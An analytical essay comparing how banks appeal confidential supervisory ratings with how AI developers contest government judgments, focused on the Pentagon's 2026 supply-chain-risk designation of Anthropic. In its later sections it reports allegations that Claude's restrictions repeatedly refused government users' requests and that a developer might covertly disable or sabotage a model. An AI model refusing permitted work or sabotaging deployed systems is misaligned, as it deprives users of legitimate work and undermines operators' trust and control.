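The best reason to keep appeals secret is that a bank might otherwise have to choose between accepting a wrong rating and alarming its depositors by contesting it. Depositors with balances above the insurance limit would have good reason to withdraw their money before the appeal was decided, so the bank could lose those deposits even if it won.

Secrecy also encourages candour. A manager is more likely to tell an examiner that a large borrower is in trouble if the conversation will stay confidential. Examiners can write more bluntly for the same reason, and a blunt report is easier to appeal than a vague one.

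These are good arguments for hiding a bank's name and current rating, but not for hiding the reasoning in an anonymous decision, the number of retaliation complaints or the results of first-stage appeals. If the FDIC disclosed, for example, that its directors had overturned six management ratings in a year, depositors would not start a run.

Withholding details of past appeals mostly hurts banks that have not appealed yet. A bank deciding whether to contest a management rating of 3 based on late audits, for example, would like to know how reviewers have treated late audits before. Appeals are so rare that there may be no similar case, or the only one may have been decided by a division director and never published. FDIC staff can consult the unpublished decisions, so they go into an appeal knowing more about past practice than the bank does.

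Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to notice patterns. If examiners in one region were unusually harsh, or often downgraded banks that had complained, each bank would know only its own case. The OCC's disclosure plan could help by letting banks give confidential information to a trade association for anonymous analysis across many banks, or for advocacy on behalf of its members. Each collection could last no more than three months. A trade association would probably be more interested in harsh ratings than lenient ones, so independent researchers should have similar access.

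A shorter limit on secrecy would also help. Depositors could learn little about a bank's present condition from a rating of 3 given five or ten years earlier. The 25-year limit may suit the most sensitive records, but for most appeal files it protects the agencies from scrutiny long after the danger of a run has passed.

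## Review by courts and by bodies outside the regulator

A bank that still disputes its rating after an internal appeal can try suing the regulator, but so far this has done banks little good. In the leading case, an Illinois bank and its successor spent almost four years in court without getting a ruling on whether the rating was right. Members of Congress have proposed giving banks a clearer right to go to court and bringing in reviewers from outside the regulator. The European Union and Britain already have versions of both.

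### Builders Bank's rating of 4

In June 2015 the FDIC examined Builders Bank and gave it a composite rating of 4. The bank thought it deserved a 3. It skipped the FDIC's internal appeal and sued the next month under the Administrative Procedure Act, asking a federal court in Chicago to find the rating arbitrary. The trial judge dismissed the case because he thought the law left ratings entirely to the FDIC.

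In January 2017 an appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, disagreed in *Builders Bank v. FDIC*, in an opinion by Judge Easterbrook (2017). The FDIC had argued that no court could review the composite rating, because capital is one of the six CAMELS components and a statute lets the agency set each bank's minimum capital "in its discretion".

Easterbrook assumed that courts could not question how much capital the FDIC requires. But he pointed out that a bank with a 1 for capital could still get a composite 4 because of the other five components, and a court could review those without questioning the capital requirement. Another appeals court had done something similar in 2012, in *Frontier State Bank v. FDIC*. While reviewing a cease-and-desist order, it considered the FDIC's findings on management, liquidity and interest-rate risk but refused to consider capital adequacy.

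He thought even a capital rating was partly reviewable. Suppose the FDIC decides that a bank needs $5 million of capital. The bank has $6 million, but examiners record a $1 million asset as a $1 million debt and conclude that it has only $4 million. A judge could correct that error but could not question the $5 million minimum.

The court held only that including capital in a rating does not necessarily put the whole rating beyond review. It did not decide whether the law leaves any of the other components to the FDIC's discretion, because neither side had argued the point. It also left the trial court to decide whether Builders Bank's suit was really a challenge to the capital requirement. American Banker's *Bank wins right to sue regulator over Camels rating* quoted a Chicago lawyer who thought the case could be a significant victory for the industry "if things work out".

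In 2018 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *Builders Bank v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*, dismissed two suits that the bank had filed over its ratings, including its 2016 rating. By then Builders Bank had left the banking business and merged into a company that was not a bank. The judge reasoned that correcting the rating of a bank that no longer existed would be meaningless, and that the refund of insurance premiums it also wanted amounted to money damages, which the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow. She assumed without deciding that courts can review ratings, although several banking associations had filed briefs asking her to settle that question.

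The successor company appealed and lost again. Easterbrook (2019), in *Builders Bank v. FDIC*, accepted that the company owned any claim to a refund. But a plaintiff can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act only if it has no other adequate remedy in court, and a separate statute lets the FDIC refund or credit overpaid premiums. The company might have sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government, or relied on the FDIC's general power to be sued. Its lawyers had raised neither possibility in time, and the court did not excuse the failure.

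A bank that stayed in business and asked for the right remedy might get further in court, but it would still have to accept some publicity. Builders Bank's rating of 4 now appears in a published court opinion. A court can seal documents, but a bank worried about its depositors may not want to depend on that.

### Decisions that the law leaves to an agency

The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge most decisions by federal agencies, with an exception for action "committed to agency discretion by law". Courts usually apply the exception when the law gives them no standard for judging the decision. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), for example, prisoners facing execution wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts presumptively cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action, because the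 agency has to choose how to use its limited resources and a judge has little basis for second-guessing that choice.

Bank ratings are different because the regulators have published definitions of each score. These definitions are vague, but judges often apply vague standards. If the agencies adopt more specific definitions when they revise CAMELS, it will be harder to argue that a court has no standard to apply.

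Some courts treat agency discretion as a limit on their own jurisdiction, which they must check even if nobody raises it. The Seventh Circuit treats it as a defence, so an agency can lose that defence by failing to raise it. In the Builders Bank case, the FDIC did not raise two other defences: that a rating is not a final decision and that the bank had never used the internal appeal. The FDIC will probably raise both in future cases.

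Review would also be limited if a court did agree to hear the case. The judge would ask whether the rating was arbitrary or lacked substantial evidence, which is close to the reasonableness standard that the Federal Reserve's second panel uses. Our community bank, downgraded from 2 to 3 over late audits, would probably win if the examiners had confused its audit dates with another bank's, but would probably lose if they had the dates right and merely took a stricter view than the judge would have. Even if the bank won, the judge would normally send the rating back to the regulator for a fresh decision rather than restore the 2.

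In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. The ruling is unlikely to help a bank much in contesting a rating, because it did not require judges to make supervisory judgments themselves, such as whether three late audits make a bank's risk management less than satisfactory.

### When a rating is final enough to challenge

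Courts normally review only final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final only if the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. A rating presumably meets the first condition once the FDIC's appeals panel has ruled. It is less clear whether a rating has legal consequences before someone uses it for something else. Easterbrook thought the rating did not appear to be final, though it might later support an order against the bank.

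Todd Phillips, a law professor and former FDIC lawyer, explains in *Litigating Supervisory Ratings* that ratings began in 1979 as a way to decide which banks needed more attention from examiners and had no direct legal effect. Congress and the agencies later made insurance premiums and permission for some activities depend on them. This creates a problem if a bank can sue only when a rating is used in one of these ways, because it may have to sue an agency that did not give the rating.

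Suppose our bank has a national charter. The OCC lowers its composite rating to 3, and the FDIC then raises its premium. If the bank sues the FDIC over the premium, the FDIC has to defend the judgment of OCC examiners. If the bank had sued the OCC as soon as it got the rating, the court might have found that the rating had not yet had any consequences for the bank. Phillips does not think current law resolves this well, and suggests that Congress may have to.

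For now, the better-established route is probably for a bank to pay the higher premium and sue for a refund. Phillips cites *American Federal Bank v. United States*, a 2006 case in which the Court of Federal Claims allowed review after a downgrade had raised a bank's premium. But the refund statute provides only that the FDIC "may" return an overpayment, and Easterbrook warned that the statute does not necessarily entitle a bank to anything.

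It is also unclear whether a bank must finish its internal appeal before suing. Under *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), an agency can require this by rule only if it suspends the decision during the appeal. Ratings normally stay in force, so a bank could argue that it can go straight to court. Few banks would be wise to try, because a judge would defer to the examiners far more than the FDIC's panel does.

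### Rulings since 2024

No court appears to have decided a direct challenge to a CAMELS rating since 2024. The nearest recent case, *Minnesota Bankers Assoc. v. FDIC*, concerned FDIC guidance on banks that charge a customer several fees when the same payment is presented more than once against insufficient funds. The banks argued that the guidance forced them to take new compliance measures and exposed them to a greater risk of enforcement. A unanimous panel of the Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit on 17 September 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Eighth Circuit affirms dismissal of MBA’s NSF guidance lawsuit against FDIC* (2025). Like Builders Bank, they challenged something that could lead to enforcement but had not yet done so.

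A federal court in Washington has considered how the FDIC calculates insurance premiums. Texas Bankers Association's *Large Bank Has Huge Liability* reports that the court recognised the agency's broad authority to design its risk-based scorecards and found its reasoning adequate. The case was about the method, so a bank could still argue that its own rating was wrong. But the decision suggests judges will be cautious about overruling the FDIC on premiums too.

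Courts have also been reluctant to interfere with formal enforcement. In August 2025, the Fifth Circuit held that a trial court could not block an FDIC order against a bank's chief executive (Orrick, *Fifth Circuit holds district court lacks jurisdiction to provide relief*, 2025). In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the FDIC's in-house hearings against a claim to a jury trial (ABA Banking Journal, *Seventh Circuit upholds FDIC’s in-house enforcement process*, 2026).

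### Whether a rating takes away liberty or property

A bank might also challenge a downgrade under the Constitution's Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from depriving anyone, including a company, of liberty or property without due process of law. The bank would first have to show that the downgrade deprived it of liberty or property.

The liberty protected by due process can include a person's good name, within limits. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the police had circulated a flyer naming a man as an active shoplifter. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation was not enough unless he also lost some legal right or status. In *Bishop v. Wood* (1976), it rejected a dismissed policeman's claim about his reputation because his employer had given him the reasons in private. A bank with a confidential rating would likewise find it hard to argue that the regulator has damaged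 its name, even though confidentiality also stops it from defending itself in public.

Property is more promising. The Supreme Court explained in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) that property includes benefits to which someone has a legitimate claim of entitlement, not just a hope of receiving. The money a bank pays in premiums is certainly property, although the bank does not own its composite 2, which examiners can revise at every examination. The owner of a bank may also have an entitlement to carry on financial business for which the law requires a composite of 1 or 2 and at least a 2 for management. But those scores depend on the examiners' judgment, and courts generally do not recognise an entitlement to something that officials may grant or refuse as they see fit.

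No court seems to have settled whether a downgrade by itself deprives a bank of property. A bank would have a better case if it waited until it had lost something specific.

### Weighing a downgrade from 2 to 3

If a court did find a deprivation, it would have to decide how much process was due. The usual test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his answers to a questionnaire and reports from his doctors. He argued that they should have given him a hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing three things:

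- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it; and
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Our bank's interest is substantial but mostly financial. If it pays premiums on $900 million and the downgrade adds 0.03 percentage points to its rate, it pays an extra $270,000 a year, or about $200,000 over a nine-month appeal. The FDIC could refund this, but nobody would compensate the bank for an expansion it had to postpone. Eldridge had more to lose, since people who depend on disability benefits may have little else to live on. The Court still thought he could wait for a hearing until after his payments stopped.

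The risk of error is hard to estimate because nobody knows how often ratings are wrong. The bank can already try to correct a mistake by responding to the examiners before they finish the report, and then by appealing twice inside the FDIC. In *Mathews*, the Court thought written evidence was usually adequate for a medical question, and it is usually adequate for deciding whether the audits were late. A hearing with witnesses might help more with the other half of the dispute, which is whether the managers were taking the problem seriously. Even there, letting the bank see the examiners' working papers would probably prevent more mistakes than letting it cross-examine the examiners, and would cost much less.

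Courts have given regulators a lot of room because the government needs to protect the insurance fund and act quickly when a bank is in danger. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court let regulators take over a savings association before giving it a hearing. But urgency is a weaker argument when the rating is a 3, which by definition means failure is unlikely. And because there are so few appeals, better procedures would not cost much.

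A court would probably find the FDIC's current process adequate for our bank, though the delay is the part most open to challenge. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which a bank official suspended after being charged with a crime could wait up to 90 days for a decision on his suspension, but it warned that a long enough delay would be unconstitutional. Our bank could wait 270 days for the panel's decision. The longer wait may be acceptable because the bank has lost less than a suspended official, but the comparison gives the FDIC a good reason to grant stays more readily.

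A bank would have a much stronger case under the test if an agency refused to explain a downgrade or gave the bank no chance to respond. Section 309 already requires an appeal, so most banks will never need to rely on the Constitution to get one.

### Bills for reviewers outside the agencies

Congress has been considering stronger review since at least 2012, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on an examination fairness bill. Hill also discusses proposals for a single "super-Ombudsman" to hear appeals from every kind of institution. These proposals would go further than her own recommendations.

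Representative Andy Barr introduced the *Bank Supervision Appeals Improvement Act of 2024* in the U.S. House that May. It would have created an appeals office inside each of the four agencies, where three-member panels would have decided appeals de novo. A bank would first have appealed to the agency's head of supervision. It could have asked for the information behind the decision, and the agency would have had 14 days to provide it.

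The panels would only have made recommendations, which the agency head would have had to accept or reject personally within 45 days. At the FDIC, every board member would have had to take part. The bank would then have had 60 days to challenge the result in a federal court of appeals. This right would have removed most of the doubt about finality, because the bank would not have had to wait for a higher premium before suing the agency that gave the rating.

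The bill had weak points. It set no deadline for the head of supervision to decide, although it set one for nearly every later step. The agency could have removed a panel member at any time. The bill did not specify how much a court should defer to the agency, so judges would probably have applied their usual lenient standard. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

The FAIR Exams Act would go further by putting the reviewers outside the agencies. It was introduced as a standalone bill in February 2025, and a committee approved it that May, according to Congress Docket's *FAIR Exams Act*. Its main ideas are now part of a larger banking bill, the Main Street Capital Access Act, whose text is in the Congressional Record (2026). That bill would set up an Office of Independent Examination Review within the FFIEC, and a three-member board would run the office and review appeals.

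| | 2024 bill | FAIR Exams provisions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where reviewers sit | An office in each agency | One office in the FFIEC |
| Who appoints them | Head of the agency | President, with the Senate's consent |
| Who they are | One person with regulatory experience, one outside professional, one with senior industry experience | Broadly the same |
| Waiting period | 10 years after leaving a regulator, for the outside professional only | 2 years after leaving a regulator or a bank; 5 years after leaving a regulator for the outside professional |
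| Term | 3 years, at most twice | 3 years, at most twice |
| Time to appeal | 30 days | 30 days |

The House passed the larger bill by 270 votes to 155 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee (Ripon Advance, *House advances Barr and Hill’s Main Street Capital Access Act to Senate*, 2026). *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate* (Williams, 2026) noted that the bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. The Senate does not appear to have passed it by early December. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

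The bill would also require examiners to list the information behind their decision if the bank asked. The management rating would no longer count separately in deciding whether a bank is "well managed", so our bank would not lose that status because of a 3 for management if its composite stayed at 2.

### The case for and against outside reviewers

The Bank Policy Institute argues that examiners increasingly use their power as a substitute for regulation, restricting banks "outside of public view and any legal oversight". If that is right, a reviewer employed by the same agency is a poor remedy. An outside board created by law would also be harder to abolish than the FDIC's first appeals office was, because only Congress could repeal that law.

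A single board for all the regulators could also make ratings more consistent. Two banks with the same late audits might now get different ratings just because the OCC examines one and the FDIC examines the other.

The most useful idea in the FAIR Exams provisions may be to have the board regularly check the quality of a sample of examinations of every type. These checks could reveal mistakes at banks that never appeal, including ratings that are too generous.

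The main argument against outside review is accountability, the reason the FDIC gave in 2022 for bringing back its old committee. It applies even more to people entirely outside the agency, who would not have to deal with a weak bank after raising its rating.

Presidential appointment brings its own risks. The bill allows no more than two of the board's three members to belong to one party, but it does not protect members from removal. It also requires all three for a quorum, so a death or resignation could stop the board's work, although members whose terms had ended would stay on until the Senate confirmed a successor.

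The board might also hear too much from bankers. It would have to meet them at least every three months to discuss examinations, but the bill requires no similar meetings with depositors or consumer groups. The two-year waiting period for former bankers is a sensible precaution that the 2024 bill lacked. That bill would have reserved a seat on each panel for someone recommended by a bank, a credit union or a trade association.

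Going to court also takes too long to be of much use to a single bank. Builders Bank waited 18 months just to learn that its case could continue, and by then the FDIC had examined it again. Court rulings would be more useful for deciding what the rating definitions mean, because every later bank could rely on them.

### The European Central Bank's review board

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises just over 100 of the largest banking groups in the euro area and other participating countries. It scores each one from 1 to 4, but banks usually dispute the legal decisions that follow from its assessment, such as how much extra capital they must hold.

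The EU regulation of 2013 that gave the ECB this job also created an Administrative Board of Review. It has five members, none of whom may be current staff of the ECB or of a national supervisor. They serve for five years and can be reappointed once. A bank has one month to ask for a review, and the board has up to two months to give its opinion. The board considers whether the decision followed the regulation in procedure and substance, but it respects the ECB's discretion.

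The opinion does not bind the ECB. Its Supervisory Board must consider the opinion and draft a new decision that withdraws, changes or repeats the original. The Governing Council, the ECB's highest body, makes the final decision. As under the 2024 US bill, outsiders advise the people responsible for supervision, who then decide. The ECB must give the bank both the opinion and the reasons for the new decision, which makes good advice awkward to ignore. The OCC's proposal has no such safeguard when the Comptroller overturns its new Appeals Board.

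A review does not suspend the original decision unless the board proposes a suspension and the Governing Council agrees. The board has generally received only a handful of requests a year. Large banks with plenty of lawyers seem nearly as reluctant to request a review as American community banks are to appeal, although a handful is a higher rate than the American one because so few banks are under direct supervision.

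A bank can also go to the EU's General Court, normally within two months, with or without asking the board first. Banks have won some important cases there. In July 2018 the court annulled ECB decisions against six large French banks. The banks had wanted to leave certain government-backed savings out of a measure of how much they had borrowed, and the court found that the ECB had made errors of law and had not properly examined how those savings worked. In September 2020 it partly annulled capital decisions against several French banks because the ECB had applied a general approach without looking at each bank's situation.

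These cases show the kind of mistake a court can find without banking expertise. The EU's highest court has since stopped judges from going much further. In *ECB v Crédit lyonnais* (2023), it overturned the General Court's ruling for the bank because that court had substituted its own view of the risk for the ECB's.

### Britain's Upper Tribunal

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks for soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a firm that disagrees with certain decisions by either regulator generally has 28 days to refer them to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. A judge normally hears the case with tribunal members who have relevant experience.

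The tribunal considers the case afresh and can look at evidence that the regulator never saw, which the FDIC's panel can do only in limited circumstances. Its power over the outcome depends on the type of case. When the regulator wants to punish someone, the tribunal decides for itself what action is appropriate. In June 2025, for example, it upheld the FCA's ban on Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, but reduced his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million.

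The tribunal's powers over supervisory decisions are weaker. It could decide these for itself too until Parliament changed the law in 2013. If the tribunal now disagrees with, say, a restriction on a bank's business, it normally has to send the decision back, and the regulator must reconsider it in line with the tribunal's findings. This is a good compromise for supervision because the regulator remains responsible for the final judgment but cannot keep relying on facts that the tribunal has rejected. An American appeals panel could work the same way if its agency insisted on making the final decision.

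The tribunal can also suspend a decision while it considers the case, provided this would not harm consumers or the market. This means that, unlike at the FDIC, someone who did not make the original decision chooses whether to suspend it.

A bank cannot refer either British regulator's private assessment to the tribunal, so our bank could not ask the tribunal to change a 3 to a 2. The bank would have to wait until the regulator used the assessment to impose a requirement, much as Easterbrook suggested for American banks.

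Most of the tribunal's published decisions concern individuals and small firms contesting bans, fines or the loss of permission to do business. Disputes between banks and the PRA over supervision are rare. One reason may be that hearings are public unless the tribunal orders otherwise.

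## How AI developers can now contest government judgments about them

No government appears to give frontier AI developers a confidential rating like CAMELS. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models by agreement with their developers, but a test report is not a score that sets a company's costs or limits its business. The European Union places some models in a higher-risk class but publishes the list.

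The nearest American case is a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of military contracts. The comparison with bank ratings is loose, because the department was a customer rather than a supervisor and made its judgment public. The case is still relevant because officials judged whether a developer could be trusted, and the company had to find a way to contest a judgment that was expensive for it.

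### How the Pentagon decided

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that it had three days to agree or be designated a risk. He also warned that he might instead declare the company essential to national security so that he could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

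On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and called the decision final. A four-page risk memo is dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. That same morning the memo's author, Emil Michael, emailed the company to say the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

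The agency announced its judgment before assessing the risk, much as if a bank supervisor had announced a rating before examining the bank. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was also the Pentagon's negotiator, whereas bank examiners do not negotiate contracts with the banks they rate. The Pentagon's own regulations required the assessment to come from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

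### What Anthropic learned, and when

Hegseth's letter gave the conclusion and allowed Anthropic 30 days to appeal to the Pentagon, but the company did not see the memo until after it sued on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) states in its appeal brief that it received one written determination, dated 3 March, on 19 March.

The law allowed the Pentagon to limit disclosure. But the Pentagon later filed the whole administrative record on the California court's public docket, and it offered no evidence that sensitive information had stopped it from giving notice earlier. So it withheld its reasons only while the company might have used them to change the decision.

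The memo's main argument was wrong, and the Pentagon would probably have learned this within days if it had sent Anthropic a draft. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before anyone can use it. The government then dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in some future version.

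After a slow internal appeal, the Pentagon reaffirmed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk in early June, about three months after the letter. Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the company complained about not hearing sooner.

Going to court also forced the government to explain what its decision covered. According to a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, or from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. This was much narrower than the ban Hegseth had announced, but by then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries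 about the measures.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had designated the company under two separate statutes, which send disputes to different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on the same day.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the company before the decision | Not in the statute; the Pentagon must inform Congress | Required, except in urgent cases |
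| Where to sue | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |
| Due process | Violated, because notice came too late | Satisfied by prompt notice and a later chance to respond |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims five months later. She read section 3252 as a law about covert sabotage, so a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary under it. The Pentagon also had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but in its letters it said that none was available without discussing any. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

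In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied the broader law, Section 4713, which covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to disrupt how it works. The majority found ample support for excluding Anthropic. The company trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether Claude could be used in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that it would perform when needed. On the First Amendment, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

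The courts disagreed partly because the statutes differed and partly because they saw similar events differently. The California order describes a case in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also raised a question about the overseas operation with a software vendor, but nobody disputes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Lin saw no sign of a saboteur in these events, while the D.C. Circuit saw reasonable grounds for doubt.

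A military buyer has good reason to avoid a product that might refuse an order, and judges are badly placed to decide how much of that risk the military should accept. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own supplier, and her ruling does not require it to use Claude.

The more troubling part of the government's case concerns the technology itself. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested at the May hearing that unpredictable AI and a lack of trust in the vendor might be enough to justify the label. One of them called the technology a "fundamental black box". In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models. If being hard to inspect counts against a model, it counts against every frontier developer, and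 the decision depends on whether the government trusts the company. A company would find that distrust about as hard to rebut as a bank finds a poor management rating.

### Whether notice can come after the decision

Both courts considered whether the government had denied Anthropic due process. Before applying the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Lin had to find that the company had lost something the Constitution protects. She found that it had, because its reputation was damaged and it also lost the right to compete for government work, and she relied on the two harms in combination.

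She then found no emergency that could justify deciding before hearing a reply. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from 18 August about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had publicly labelled a "Chinese military company". Under that ruling, unless the government shows a particular need for speed, it must tell the company what it is considering, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before it decides.

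The D.C. Circuit reached a different conclusion in Anthropic's case a month later. Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the decision, but it lets an agency head delay both when an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The company must then get its chance to respond as soon as practicable. The majority thought the Pentagon had met the constitutional standard by giving prompt notice of the exclusion and its reasons, followed by a fair opportunity to contest them.

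The urgency is hard to see from the timetable. Hegseth allowed the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude, and his negotiator was still exchanging contract drafts on the day the letter arrived. Keeping Claude out of new systems during the changeover might have been urgent, but even then, waiting a week for a written reply would have done little harm.

Lin's reasoning would help a developer less if its rating were confidential, because part of the injury she found was a public accusation. Like a bank, the developer might have to lose something specific, such as permission to release a model, before it could challenge the rating.

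### The request for a rehearing

In California, Judge Lin ruled against the first designation, the ban on dealing with military contractors, and the order to other federal agencies. The section 4713 exclusion remains because that ruling did not undo Anthropic's defeat in Washington.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the petition, two of the company's main arguments are that the ruling hands the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had dissented from the September ruling.

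Other critics focus on how widely the ruling could apply. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what makes them a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The court had apparently not answered the petition by early December.

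Anthropic still got help from the courts much faster than Builders Bank did. Lin issued her temporary order 17 days after the company sued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a military conflict. But the court sped up the case and decided it in 200 days, fewer than the 270 an FDIC appeal can take.

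The company could also argue in public, which a bank cannot do. Employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did 149 former judges. Publicity had caused much of the harm, but it also brought the company allies and let outsiders check the government's reasons.

### Review rights in the EU's AI Act

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that the dispute could not have taken this form in Europe. That is fair for ordinary AI regulation, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. A supplier dropped by a European defence ministry would have to look for its rights in other law.

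The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, power over companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The Act's closest equivalent to a rating is the classification of a model as posing "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it for dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

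A provider whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue at the same time that the model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. In that case the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. This is almost the reverse of the FDIC's rule, under which reviewers ignore anything that changed after the examination. A European developer that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start has to go to court.

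The Commission can also tell a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market. Under the Act, such decisions are subject to protections from a 2019 regulation on product safety. The Commission must state its exact grounds, tell the provider how to challenge them and normally allow at least 10 working days for a response. In urgent cases it can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review its action. This exception resembles the one in section 4713, and the required review makes it somewhat safer.

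Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives the provider access to the evidence in its own file, subject to confidentiality and business secrets. That limit could matter a great deal if part of the case came from testing a competitor's model. The Act leaves the detailed procedure to separate rules.

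The Court of Justice of the European Union has "unlimited jurisdiction" over these fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. If the Commission imposed the maximum fine of €600 million on a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the court could reduce it to €200 million without sending the case back. If the fine were instead €200 million, the developer would risk a larger one by appealing.

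The judges have less power over an order to withdraw a model than over a fine. They can annul the order if the Commission made a legal or factual error, but they cannot replace it with their own. The order also stays in force during the case unless they suspend it. The AI Act therefore provides its fullest review for fines, although a developer might lose far more from several months off the market.

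### Who would have to go to court under the US proposals

Congress has not given any federal regulator general power to block a frontier model. Three major proposals would do so, according to Transformer's December survey, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and have it arrange evaluations of models. Anthropic has circulated a fourth proposal, which Politico published in October and The Next Web described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

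The first three entries in the last column of the table are based on the assumption that ordinary administrative law would apply. Under that law, a company that challenges an agency's decision has to show that the decision was unlawful.

| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Who would have to prove their case in court |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Block it as dangerous | Developer |
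| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Refuse the approval it needs before release | Developer |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Block it, or require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Developer |
| Anthropic's bill | Show a court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Government |

The proposals differ most in what happens during a dispute. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a slow regulator could do as much damage as a hostile one. Under Anthropic's bill, the model would stay available until the government persuaded a judge to block it.

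The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Developers may welcome that, but it could hurt them in an appeal. A bank contesting its rating can at least argue from the published definition of a 3 rating, and a developer contesting a block would want an equally definite standard to compare its model with.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, the arrangement closest to bank examination. On-site evaluators would be less likely to make Michael's mistake about how the technology works. But a company contesting their conclusions would also see them every day, so developers might come to share banks' fear of retaliation.

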